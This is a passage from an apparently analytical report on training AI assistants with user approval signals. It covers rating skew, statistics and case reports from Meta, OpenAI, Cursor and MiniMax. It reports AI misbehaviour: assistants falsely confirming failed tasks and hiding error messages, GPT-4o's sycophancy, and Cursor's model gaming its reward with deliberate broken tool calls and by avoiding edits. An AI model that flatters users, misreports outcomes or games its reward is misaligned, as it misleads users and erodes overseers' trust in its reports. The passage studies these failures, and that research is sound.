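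Assistants can also cause the mistake by misreporting what they did. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users, found that users often believed failed tasks were complete. In two categories of failure, the agent's final reply did not match the outcome 45% and 26% of the time.

### Why a better reader would not help

The booking assistant's customer sees the same confirmation whether or not the booking was cancelled, so they are equally likely to say thanks in both cases. Their thanks are therefore not evidence that the cancellation happened. Even someone who could tell exactly what the customer believes couldn't learn the outcome from it, because the customer doesn't know whether the booking still exists.

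Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove a more general version of this for people who compare responses while seeing only part of what happened. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 90% chance that a confirmation is true. The value the customer places on seeing one is then

0.9 × value of a real cancellation + 0.1 × value of a false confirmation

The total is 0.9 if a real cancellation is worth 1 and a false confirmation 0, if both are worth 0.9, or if a real cancellation is worth 0 and a false confirmation 9. The customer would give the same feedback in all three cases, so a learner could not work out which values are right, however much feedback it received, even if it knew the customer's beliefs exactly.

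In the general proof, a matrix B converts the values of the possible outcomes, G, into the values a person expects after seeing each observation. Adding any G′ for which B × G′ = 0 to G leaves the feedback unchanged. If some nonzero G′ of this kind is possible in the task, what the person wants cannot be determined from feedback alone.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for this problem and trains the model to produce whatever looks best to the person. Lang and colleagues prove that when this leads to worse behavior than training on the true values, the model must make people overestimate its results more often, waste effort on making good results visible, or both. In one of their examples, an assistant that installs software hides the error messages when an installation fails.

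In some tasks, a learner can resolve the ambiguity and infer people's values if it knows what they can see and what they believe. When the researchers built this knowledge into a learner, it found the best behavior in three of four small simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. But this approach requires an accurate model of each person's beliefs, which a deployed assistant would not normally have.

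Training without a separate reader runs into the same limit. The method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, shows the model the user's next message and recalculates how likely each token of its earlier response would be. Each token's advantage is

log π(token | prompt, user's next message) − log π(token | prompt)

An irrelevant message hardly changes these probabilities, so the method learns little from it and doesn't need a separate judge to filter it out. Qwen3-8B improved on all the reported benchmarks after training on 14,000 real conversations. But if customers send the same thanks after true and false confirmations, their thanks can't show which confirmations were true.

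More evidence about the task can help AI judges avoid approving failed conversations. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two kinds of judge on a set of conversations, 40.2% of which had failed. One kind saw the customer's goal and the assistant's tool calls, and 20.0% of the conversations it approved had failed. The other saw neither and rated how the conversation felt, and 32.7% of the conversations it approved had failed. They conclude that a judge's evidence matters more than its capability. But the two judges also answered different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidence.

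Other work treats a user's approval as a sign of success. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed parameters learn through a memory system, using an error-free check of the final database. The paper lists a customer's confirmation that the problem is solved as a real-world equivalent of this check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, give "thanks, looks good" as an example of strong evidence of quality. Their personal assistant adapted to simulated users' preferences in about 10 sessions. Relying on thanks is safer for learning preferences than for checking database changes, because users can often tell from a response whether it suits them but often can't tell whether a database has changed.

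### Correct lessons can narrow a model

In the true-outcome runs on *τ²-Bench*, the models learned only from successes, yet their overall scores fell. About three quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often, even though there were more than twice as many retail tasks to practice. The larger model improved on airline tasks, but its retail score fell from 11% to 6% and its telecom score from 32% to 10%.

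The retail change is about two of 40 exam tasks and could easily be noise. The telecom decline is more convincing, since it happened in all six true-outcome runs and exceeded 10 points in four of them. There was no comparison run without training, but it is not obvious why an unchanged model would get worse at telecom in every run.

A possible explanation is that learning from successes favors whatever a model already does well. The model succeeds more often on easy tasks, so those tasks supply most of the next night's lessons. Kongsilp suggests balancing the stored lessons across skills but did not test this. The lack of telecom practice may also have been enough to cause forgetting, even if the other lessons had been well balanced.

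### Users who can see the result

Two longer-term studies with real people had better results, in games where users could see the model's actions. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) had people give written instructions to an agent in a card-collecting game and press a positive or negative button as they watched it act. Over 11 rounds of deployment and retraining, the agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. In a final comparison, the original agent scored 70.4%, so about a quarter of the improvement came from people learning to give better instructions.

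In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people described abstract shapes for an 8-billion-parameter model to select. The model inferred approval from what people said next, and its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds. The original model scored 33% when the researchers redeployed it at the end, so the improvement did not come from people getting better at the task.

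This study also tested abstention by comparing a reader that had to call every reaction positive or negative with one that could also call it neutral. The reader without the neutral option worked better because it provided more data, though with slightly more noise. This fits Kongsilp's results if the harm from a mistake depends on the number of lessons. A few false approvals hardly matter among about 2,400 turns per round, but a single one can ruin a run when the first night has six lessons or fewer.

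It may also matter whether each round of training starts from the initial model or continues from the previous round. In both studies, the main method restarted from the initial model each round and trained on all the data collected so far. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that kept training the same model, and one version of it got worse and began producing invalid commands. That method also used a different training objective, so the cause is unclear. Kongsilp's true-outcome runs on WebShop trained the same adapter every night without getting worse, so continuous training is not always harmful.

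## Observation: how skewed feedback on deployed assistants is

The simulated shoppers in Kongsilp's experiments reacted to every attempt, but users of real assistants rate few responses. In public records, between about half and 84% of explicit ratings are positive, and complaints outnumber praise in written follow-up messages. Feedback comes close to constant approval mainly when developers count silence as satisfaction.

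### Approval and complaint by channel

Meta put the chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each message. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 2.8 million of its messages and found that 31% of users gave feedback and 19% of conversations contained at least one rating.

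*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest public figures for a current assistant, based on a sample of 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published the share of thumbs-up ratings for ChatGPT and Gemini. No public set of ratings from a large assistant appears to be 95% or more positive.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a model to infer users' satisfaction with ChatGPT from what they wrote. The model could also see up to ten earlier messages, according to a co-author on the blog forklightning. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* reports the resulting ratios of good to bad interactions.

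*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) compared two sources of feedback on a coding assistant for Google's own developers. The study counted button clicks across about 36,000 turns by 372 developers and used a model to classify the tone of each message that followed a response.

| Channel | Messages with a clear reaction | Positive share of those reactions |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, buttons, 2022 | 4.5% | 51% |
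| Claude, buttons, October 2025 | not published | 84% |
| ChatGPT, inferred satisfaction, July 2025 | not published | over 80% |
| Google coding assistant, buttons, 2025 | 0.6% | not published |
| Google coding assistant, tone of the next message, 2025 | 8% | about 12% |

Some positive signals are even rarer. For example, Meta's users gave a "love" reaction to about 0.1% of responses. The next section covers this reaction's effects on training.

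Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found the same shortage of written praise in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Complaints were common in later messages and praise was rare. Part of this imbalance comes from the labels, which include four kinds of negative feedback and one of positive. A user who rephrases a question or asks for a label on a graph's axis counts as giving negative feedback, even if the first response was a reasonable start.

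### Who answers, and when

The positive share of ratings depends on who chooses to rate:

odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = odds that a user is satisfied × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users)

The same assistant could receive very different ratings depending on which users click the feedback button. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are nine times as likely to click, the ratings split evenly. If satisfied users are twice as likely to click, about 95% of the ratings are positive.

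BlenderBot 3 shows a moderate version of this effect. In a study by Xu and colleagues, crowdworkers judged 83% of its sampled messages to be good. Combined with the number of ratings, this suggests that users gave a thumbs-up to about 2.0% of good messages and a thumbs-down to 5.8% of bad ones. Users were almost three times as likely to complain about a bad message as to praise a good one, which helps explain why the chatbot got as many complaints as compliments even though most of its messages were good.

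In written messages, people also have a practical reason to complain. Nam and colleagues point out that a complaint or clarification may be necessary to get a better response, while praise usually isn't. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. One dissatisfied developer can therefore contribute several complaints, while a satisfied one can leave without commenting. This motive is weaker for feedback buttons because clicking thumbs-down doesn't improve the answer.

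Asking people directly produces far more answers. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), participants were supposed to send feedback after each completed analysis, and they sent 96 submissions for 111 conversations. A high response rate limits self-selection, but study participants may be kinder than ordinary users.

Even if the overall share of thumbs-up ratings is misleading, ratings may still show which tasks an assistant handles better. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's Copilot and relied mainly on a random sample of conversations, because they were concerned that users' choice of whether to rate would skew the ratings. Yet across different kinds of work, the thumbs-up share correlated above 0.75 with a model's estimate of how often Copilot completed the task. The model judged completion from the conversation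 alone, so it could miss the same hidden failures as the user.

### What silence means

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) notes that a user who moves on to the next question may be satisfied or displeased. The BlenderBot 3 records give a rough idea of how common each is.

| User's rating | Messages | Crowdworkers judged good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
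| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, all reasons | 55,798 | about 49% |

Unrated messages were nearly as good as liked ones, so the lack of a rating was a mildly favorable sign on average. But there were so many unrated messages that they included about 93% of all the bad ones.

If developers count silence as approval, 98% of these messages pass, and J, the gap between the pass rates of good and bad responses, is only about 0.05. Among the messages that users rated, J is about 0.47. These estimates treat the crowdworkers' verdicts as correct, although crowdworkers can't see hidden failures either. Even so, they show how a developer can turn sparse but fairly informative feedback into the near-constant approval described in the earlier sections.

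The approval rate in the Google data depends just as much on how neutral turns are counted. About 7% of turns had a negative tone, 1% a positive one and 75% a neutral one, and the rest were opening messages. Ignoring the neutral turns gives an approval rate of about 12%, while counting them as approval gives 92%.

Developers can instead look for signs of approval in what users do next. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained models on BlenderBot conversations to predict several such signs. For each test prompt, they generated 20 candidate responses and chose the one with the highest predicted score. They had crowdworkers compare the chosen responses with the original chatbot's, and used a language model to check them for undesirable behavior.

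| Sign of approval | Wins minus losses (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Reply is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any user reply favored provocative responses and didn't improve quality. Selecting for long replies improved quality but also made unfriendly responses more common, perhaps because annoyed users write back at length. Selecting for joyful replies did better on both quality and friendliness, but this depends on users expressing their feelings, which the Google developers rarely did.

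### How a high baseline hides an improvement

Even honest, representative ratings carry less information when nearly all of them agree. Suppose a new version of an assistant multiplies the odds of approval by 1.5. If half of users approved before, the odds go from 1 to 1.5 and approval rises to 60%. If 95% approved before, the odds go from 19 to 28.5, and approval rises only to 96.6%.

For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, the number of ratings needed for each version is approximately

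n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates before and after.

| Approval before | Approval after | Ratings needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17.6% | 755 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 83.7% | 88.5% | 810 |
| 95% | 96.6% | 2,430 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 11,800 |

Detecting the improvement takes about twice as many ratings at Claude's published rate as at 50%, and more than six times as many at 95%. A strong skew toward complaints has a similar effect, as the first row shows.

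These numbers are manageable for a company with millions of users. If users rate 0.6% of responses, collecting 2,430 ratings takes about 405,000 responses, which a popular assistant can produce quickly but a small deployment can't. The 372 Google developers left only about 200 ratings in nine weeks. Comparing two versions is also easier than training on individual responses, because each response usually gets at most one rating, so the noise in that rating can't be averaged out.

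More ratings don't help if the remaining differences reflect the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to leave moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, and these users often showed signs of regret. This fits the earlier distinction between feedback from people who can see a bad outcome and those who can't, although users with different problems may simply rate differently.

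Praise can also reward behavior the developer wants to prevent. In the LMSYS conversations, Liu and colleagues found many cases of users praising a model to encourage it to carry out harmful requests. In WildChat, praise tended to follow clear and demanding questions instead, so whether praise is a useful or harmful signal can depend on the product.

### Rising approval and rating inflation

Published approval rates have risen. Claude's thumbs-up share fell from 75.7% in October 2024 to 72.8% in December, then rose to 83.7% in October 2025. According to Solveo, ChatGPT had about three good interactions for every bad one in late 2024 and more than four by July 2025.

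Better models are an obvious explanation for the rise in approval, but changes in use could also contribute. Solveo gives ratios of over 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, so approval would rise if people asked for less technical help. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of ChatGPT messages to 5% over a year. By itself, this would raise the overall approval rate by only about half a percentage point, and the growth in multimedia use would lower it. These shifts therefore explain little of the rise for ChatGPT. For Claude, the share of ratings on software development fell while the share on personal topics grew, but the effect on approval is unknown.

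Dissatisfied users may also leave. In the Google study, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to return in the next four, with a correlation of 0.15. If this happens on a larger scale, approval rises because dissatisfied users have stopped giving feedback.

Online marketplaces, which have a longer history of collecting feedback, show how it can become skewed. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a labor market where employers publicly rate the freelancers they hire. Ratings rose over the years by more than improvements in the work could explain. The economists attribute much of this to employers' reluctance to harm a freelancer's prospects. As high ratings become normal, an honest middling score does more damage, so employers become even less willing to give one. This makes the ratings less useful for identifying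 who does good work.

This pressure should be weaker for AI assistants. A thumbs-down is private and doesn't threaten anyone's income, and a user has no average score to compare it with. Rating inflation in marketplaces therefore shows that ratings can lose meaning over time, but not that Claude's or ChatGPT's have. Developers could test this by occasionally serving an old version to a random group of current users, much as Suhr and Artzi did with their original agent. If its approval has risen too, the users or their standards have changed.

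### What complaints reveal

The case for keeping user feedback depends on what it can add to a model's own judgment. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to revise faulty responses, with and without a complaint. In one set of cases, Gemini 3 Flash, one of the two revising models, inserted a known error into a good response and wrote the complaint. The other set used real conversations.

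| Cases | Model revising | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Some of these complaints explained the problem more fully than others. In a smaller test with inserted errors, just saying that the response was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, still raised the share of fixes by 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

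A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions. In the real cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, it preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. With inserted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that models have trouble judging the same problems they have trouble fixing, so a developer who replaces users with an AI judge may lose the corrections the model most needs.

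The results with inserted errors are the stronger evidence. In the real conversations, a model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint, which favors the revision written with access to the complaint. Human checkers also agreed with that model only weakly on real cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on inserted errors.

The study also left out praise, and it excluded about half of the real complaints because they didn't apply to other users. A request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, for example, doesn't mean the original was wrong. The study didn't train any models. Liu and colleagues did, and found that using the content of complaints helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame unreliable judges for such disappointing results, but testing that explanation would require a training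 experiment with known errors.

### Comparing two responses

Asking users which of two responses is better avoids the ceiling on approval. A user who would give both a thumbs-up can still prefer one, and a habit of clicking thumbs-up no longer affects the result. Many of the LMSYS conversations come from a website that asks users to compare answers from two unnamed models side by side.

As responses improve, however, more comparisons end in ties. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared revisions of the inserted errors, it declared a tie in 35.0% of cases for the stronger model's revisions and 14.5% for the weaker model's. Human users may declare ties at different rates.

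How developers treat ties can change the apparent result. Suppose a new version wins 12 of 100 comparisons, loses 8 and ties 80. Leaving out the ties gives it a 60% win rate. Pang and colleagues instead subtract losses from wins, which would give a lead of 4 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but the 60% win rate makes a small improvement sound substantial.

Forcing users to choose is worse, because those with no preference then pick at random. Suppose users who do have a preference choose the new version 60% of the time. The table shows how many comparisons it takes to detect this, again with 5% significance and 80% power.

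| Share of real ties | Users can report a tie | Users must guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 194 | 194 |
| 35% | 300 | 460 |
| 80% | 970 | 4,900 |

Guesses also affect training, because DPO would learn from these arbitrary choices as if they were real preferences.

Comparing responses also takes more effort than a click. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked people to compare revisions and found it very difficult, because the responses were long and the topics required specialized knowledge. And a comparison can't reveal what neither response shows, such as which of two identically worded confirmations is true.

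## Case reports: assistants trained on user approval

A few developers have published results from training assistants on the sparse, skewed feedback described in the previous section. Approval in these cases was close to constant. Some responses did get better reactions than others, but the differences depended on tone, timing and the type of conversation as well as on quality. Approval also depended only partly on whether an answer was true, since users often couldn't tell.

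### Hearts at Meta

Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a response, and about 0.1% of responses get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more hearts. Hearts are too rare to serve directly as a reward. If every response had a 0.1% chance of a heart, 99.2% of groups of eight responses would contain none and would cause no update under GRPO. The researchers instead trained a reward model to predict hearts from the response and up to ten turns of conversation. To give it more positive examples, they raised the share of responses with hearts to 10% of its million training examples.

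They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A 10-point increase in the share of first-day responses with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, while the same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. These correlations may not be causal, since people who enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and stay longer.

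The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, Llama wrote four responses and trained on the best one. Helpfulness and safety had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
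|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 more hearts per million responses. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for this increase and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many.

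The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so a percentage change in it means little. Under the reward model formula in the first section, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's response about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues generally found hearts and helpfulness positively correlated, so the drop need not come from a conflict between them. They suggest that the third objective left less of the training effort for the other two. Safety violations increased by about the same amount at both weights.

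The "bye" responses have a clearer cause. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and it kept saying goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

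Still, "bye" can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. If these messages remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall rate by about 2%. Most of the other 26 points probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers noticed in the responses and confirmed with a sentiment classifier. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Response length hardly changed.

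The reward model was fairly accurate at predicting hearts. Its average score rose by 33% from the original version to the one with the highest weight, while the actual increase in hearts was 28%. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so predicting hearts more accurately would not have made the model more truthful.

### Thumbs that depend on the conversation

Meta had similar problems in a product that lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the product's model. The main reward came from annotators' comparisons of responses. The team also trained models to predict user signals, such as a thumbs-up or a reply within ten minutes.

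In a small study, the thumbs-up model compared versions similarly to the annotators' reward model. But the team found four biases that made such models unsuitable as a direct reward.

| What users do | What a model trained on their thumbs favors |
|---|---|
| Skip the clarifying questions and rate the final answer | Long answers over clarifying questions |
| Give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes | Flattery |
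| Rate some types of conversation more positively than others | The type of conversation, whatever the reply |
| React to how the conversation has gone so far | Replies that follow a satisfied message |

To see how large the third bias can be, suppose half of all ratings come from romantic role-play, where 95% are positive, and half from image requests, where 60% are. A reward model that uses only the type of conversation, not the response, will score a random liked response above a random disliked one 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Han and colleagues' reward model scored 85% by the same measure. A good result on separate conversations therefore doesn't prove that a model can compare two replies to the same prompt.

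Han and colleagues tested whether ratings from separate conversations can teach a reward model to compare replies. They took pairs of responses that annotators had compared, kept one response from each pair at random and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the full pairs. But each prompt was equally likely to end up with a good or a bad label, so the type of conversation could not predict the label, as it can with real ratings. *UXBench* (2026) partly addresses this problem by training a judge of user experience on nearly equal numbers of positive and negative ratings. This removes the overall skew, but the judge can still use the type of conversation to predict the rating unless the ratings are also balanced within each type.

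The shortcut matters in training even though GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. A reward model that scores mostly by recognizing the conversation gives those responses nearly the same score, and GRPO's normalization can then magnify the effect of minor differences in length or flattery.

### A failed version and a limited role for thumbs

The twelfth version, V12, failed differently. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored V12's responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but on conversations from internal testers it did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test, the share of days on which people used the product barely changed (+0.05%), and active users used it 2.9% less.

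Nie and colleagues conclude that V12 had overfitted the reward model, meaning that training had pushed it toward responses the reward model could not judge reliably. They don't say that the thumbs models caused this. V12 also used far more emojis than most versions, but emojis alone can't explain the failure, because V11 did the same and raised use among active users by 18.2%. The team now aims to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%.

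Because of V12 and the four biases, the team did not use thumbs as a direct reward. It uses the thumbs-up and continuation models only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses, and trains on the best ones. All candidates for a prompt share the same conversation, so its type and earlier mood can't determine which one ranks highest. Ranking also limits the change in each round, because choosing the best of k candidates can make a response at most k times as common among the selected examples as it was before selection.

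However, ranking does not remove the preference for long answers or flattery, and its limit applies only to a single round. Han and colleagues' model also learned from the best of four candidates, and over roughly 10,000 steps it came to say goodbye almost four times as often. The low weight on the thumbs models and the limit on the reward model's preference may therefore protect Meta's characters more than ranking does.

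Another experiment by Nie and colleagues shows that a habit can grow even when it is hidden from the reward model. They removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the earlier turns in the training prompts, whose style the model tends to copy. Emojis might also have become more common because they accompany cheerful wording, which the reward model could still reward. Repeating the training with emojis also removed from the prompts would help separate the two explanations.

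### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Most tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, giving more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts, and later called this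 the wrong decision.

The company is less certain about the cause, but its early assessment is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither this post nor OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* compares versions of the model trained with and without the new reward.

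A secondary reward can change which response wins even if its weight is small. Suppose the main reward gives an honest criticism 0.60 and a flattering answer 0.50, while the thumbs model gives them 0.50 and 0.90. If the thumbs score is added with a weight of 0.2, the honest criticism still wins by 0.70 to 0.68, but at a weight of 0.3 the flattering answer wins by 0.77 to 0.75. The closer the main scores are, the less weight it takes to reverse the order. OpenAI has not published its weights, so it is unclear whether this happened in GPT-4o.

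In a later newspaper investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that teams at OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, but they describe no experiment that isolated this cause.

The reward added in April can't explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version that OpenAI restored. User feedback may still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, because OpenAI says that it already used thumbs ratings to shape its models' behavior.

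The users' reactions were weak evidence that the update was safe, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI's tests with users track thumbs ratings, preferences between two responses and patterns of use. Four employees told the reporters that users of the April version were more likely to return each day. If training makes a model more flattering and users like flattery, all these measures can improve together. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model's behavior against OpenAI's guidelines.

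### Live training at Cursor and MiniMax

In early 2026, two other companies described how they use live signals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model on users' responses and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model's edits became 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

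These signals are closer to the outcome than a heart is, because a programmer will often remove code that doesn't work. The model still learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. The model then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples earned no reward, so broken calls probably became more common because penalties made ordinary attempts at these tasks less likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

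The model also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because users trying to get work done will object. This argument is stronger for missing edits than for flattery, which users may enjoy.

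MiniMax is a Chinese developer of role-play chatbots. Its post *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* states that models trained directly on likes, dislikes, number of turns or session length tend either to overfit to extreme, low-quality patterns such as clickbait or to drift toward an average style and lose their variety. The post gives no measurements of either effect.

MiniMax instead has annotators use the product as ordinary users would. It corrects for differences in their habits and discards signals on poor responses, even those people liked. It also monitors entropy and stops training when variety drops sharply, which often happens by the second pass through the data. MiniMax found that session length was a better guide to satisfaction than the number of turns, so the choice of signal seems to matter even among rough measures of engagement.

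### What training finds when quality explains little

In all of these cases, approval depended on something besides quality, and training found it. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the predicted approval of a response is

r = a × quality + b × cheerfulness

where quality and cheerfulness are independent, normally distributed and measured in standard deviations. The best policy under a KL penalty then raises average quality by a/β and average cheerfulness by b/β. If quality explains 10% of the variation in predicted approval and cheerfulness explains 90%, then b is three times a, and cheerfulness rises three times as much as quality.

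Quality still improves in this example. But if the two features have a correlation of ρ, the change in quality is (a + ρb)/β. When b is three times a, quality falls if ρ is below −1/3. The correlation could be that negative when users ask for criticism, because honest criticism is usually less cheerful. So approval can be a useful signal for some requests and a harmful one for others.

Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, so this model predicts that training on hearts alone would make responses more helpful, at least at first. The drop in helpfulness could have come from reduced effort on the other objectives, or the correlation could have broken down as responses became more cheerful.

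Clarifying questions show how the result depends on the signal. Meta's thumbs models discouraged them because users waited for the final answer before rating, while Cursor's reward encouraged too many because a question carried no risk of a bad edit. Neither signal measured whether the user's request was unclear.

A reward model trained on other evidence besides user approval may avoid some of these effects. Claude conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings, as the previous section described. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit responses with this risk, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and selected the ones that the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection did not substantially change the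 share of harmful answers. The reward model therefore lacked the strong preference for them that the raw ratings suggested, but it didn't correct the behavior either.

### No control for informativeness

These cases fit the idea that training reinforces whatever explains approval when quality doesn't, but they can't prove it. None of the developers varied how closely approval tracked quality while holding everything else constant. Han and colleagues came closest, but they varied only the weight on hearts. OpenAI changed several parts of training at once, and Nie and colleagues did not connect V12's failure to the thumbs models. Cursor's two fixes are stronger causal evidence, because each problem went away after a specific change to the reward, but both problems came from how Cursor calculated the reward, not from uninformative user approval.

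Ratings from deployment are also limited because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a different response. A flattering conversation may get a thumbs-up because of the flattery, or because people who invite flattery rate generously.

These cases may also be unrepresentative. Developers can describe only the failures they notice, and uses of the word "bye" are much easier to count than a slight loss of candor. Developers may also have little reason to write about a thumbs signal that worked as intended.

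A controlled test could extend Han and colleagues' experiment with two more versions of the reward model. For the first, the researchers would randomly shuffle the hearts among responses within each type of conversation. This would keep the number of hearts and the differences between types, but remove the link between each heart and the response that earned it. If training on this version lowered helpfulness as much as training on real hearts did, the cause would be diluted training effort or noise rather than anything users preferred.

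For the second, the researchers would give the same number of hearts to the responses that experts had judged best. If goodbyes became common only with the real hearts, the cause would be what users reward, not how rarely they reward it. Mixing real and expert hearts in different proportions would show how the results change as approval depends more on quality. Each of Han and colleagues' training runs took one or two days on 256 processors, so a large developer could run the comparison.

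## Values: what happens to dispositions that feedback no longer tests

Meta's model learned to say goodbye because users responded to goodbyes with hearts. A different problem arises when an assistant gets the same approval whether or not it shows a disposition. Suppose the booking assistant's developers taught it to admit failures, but its new customers click thumbs-up on both admissions and false confirmations. After months of training on those clicks, the assistant might still admit failures, or it might have stopped.

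### What counts as a value

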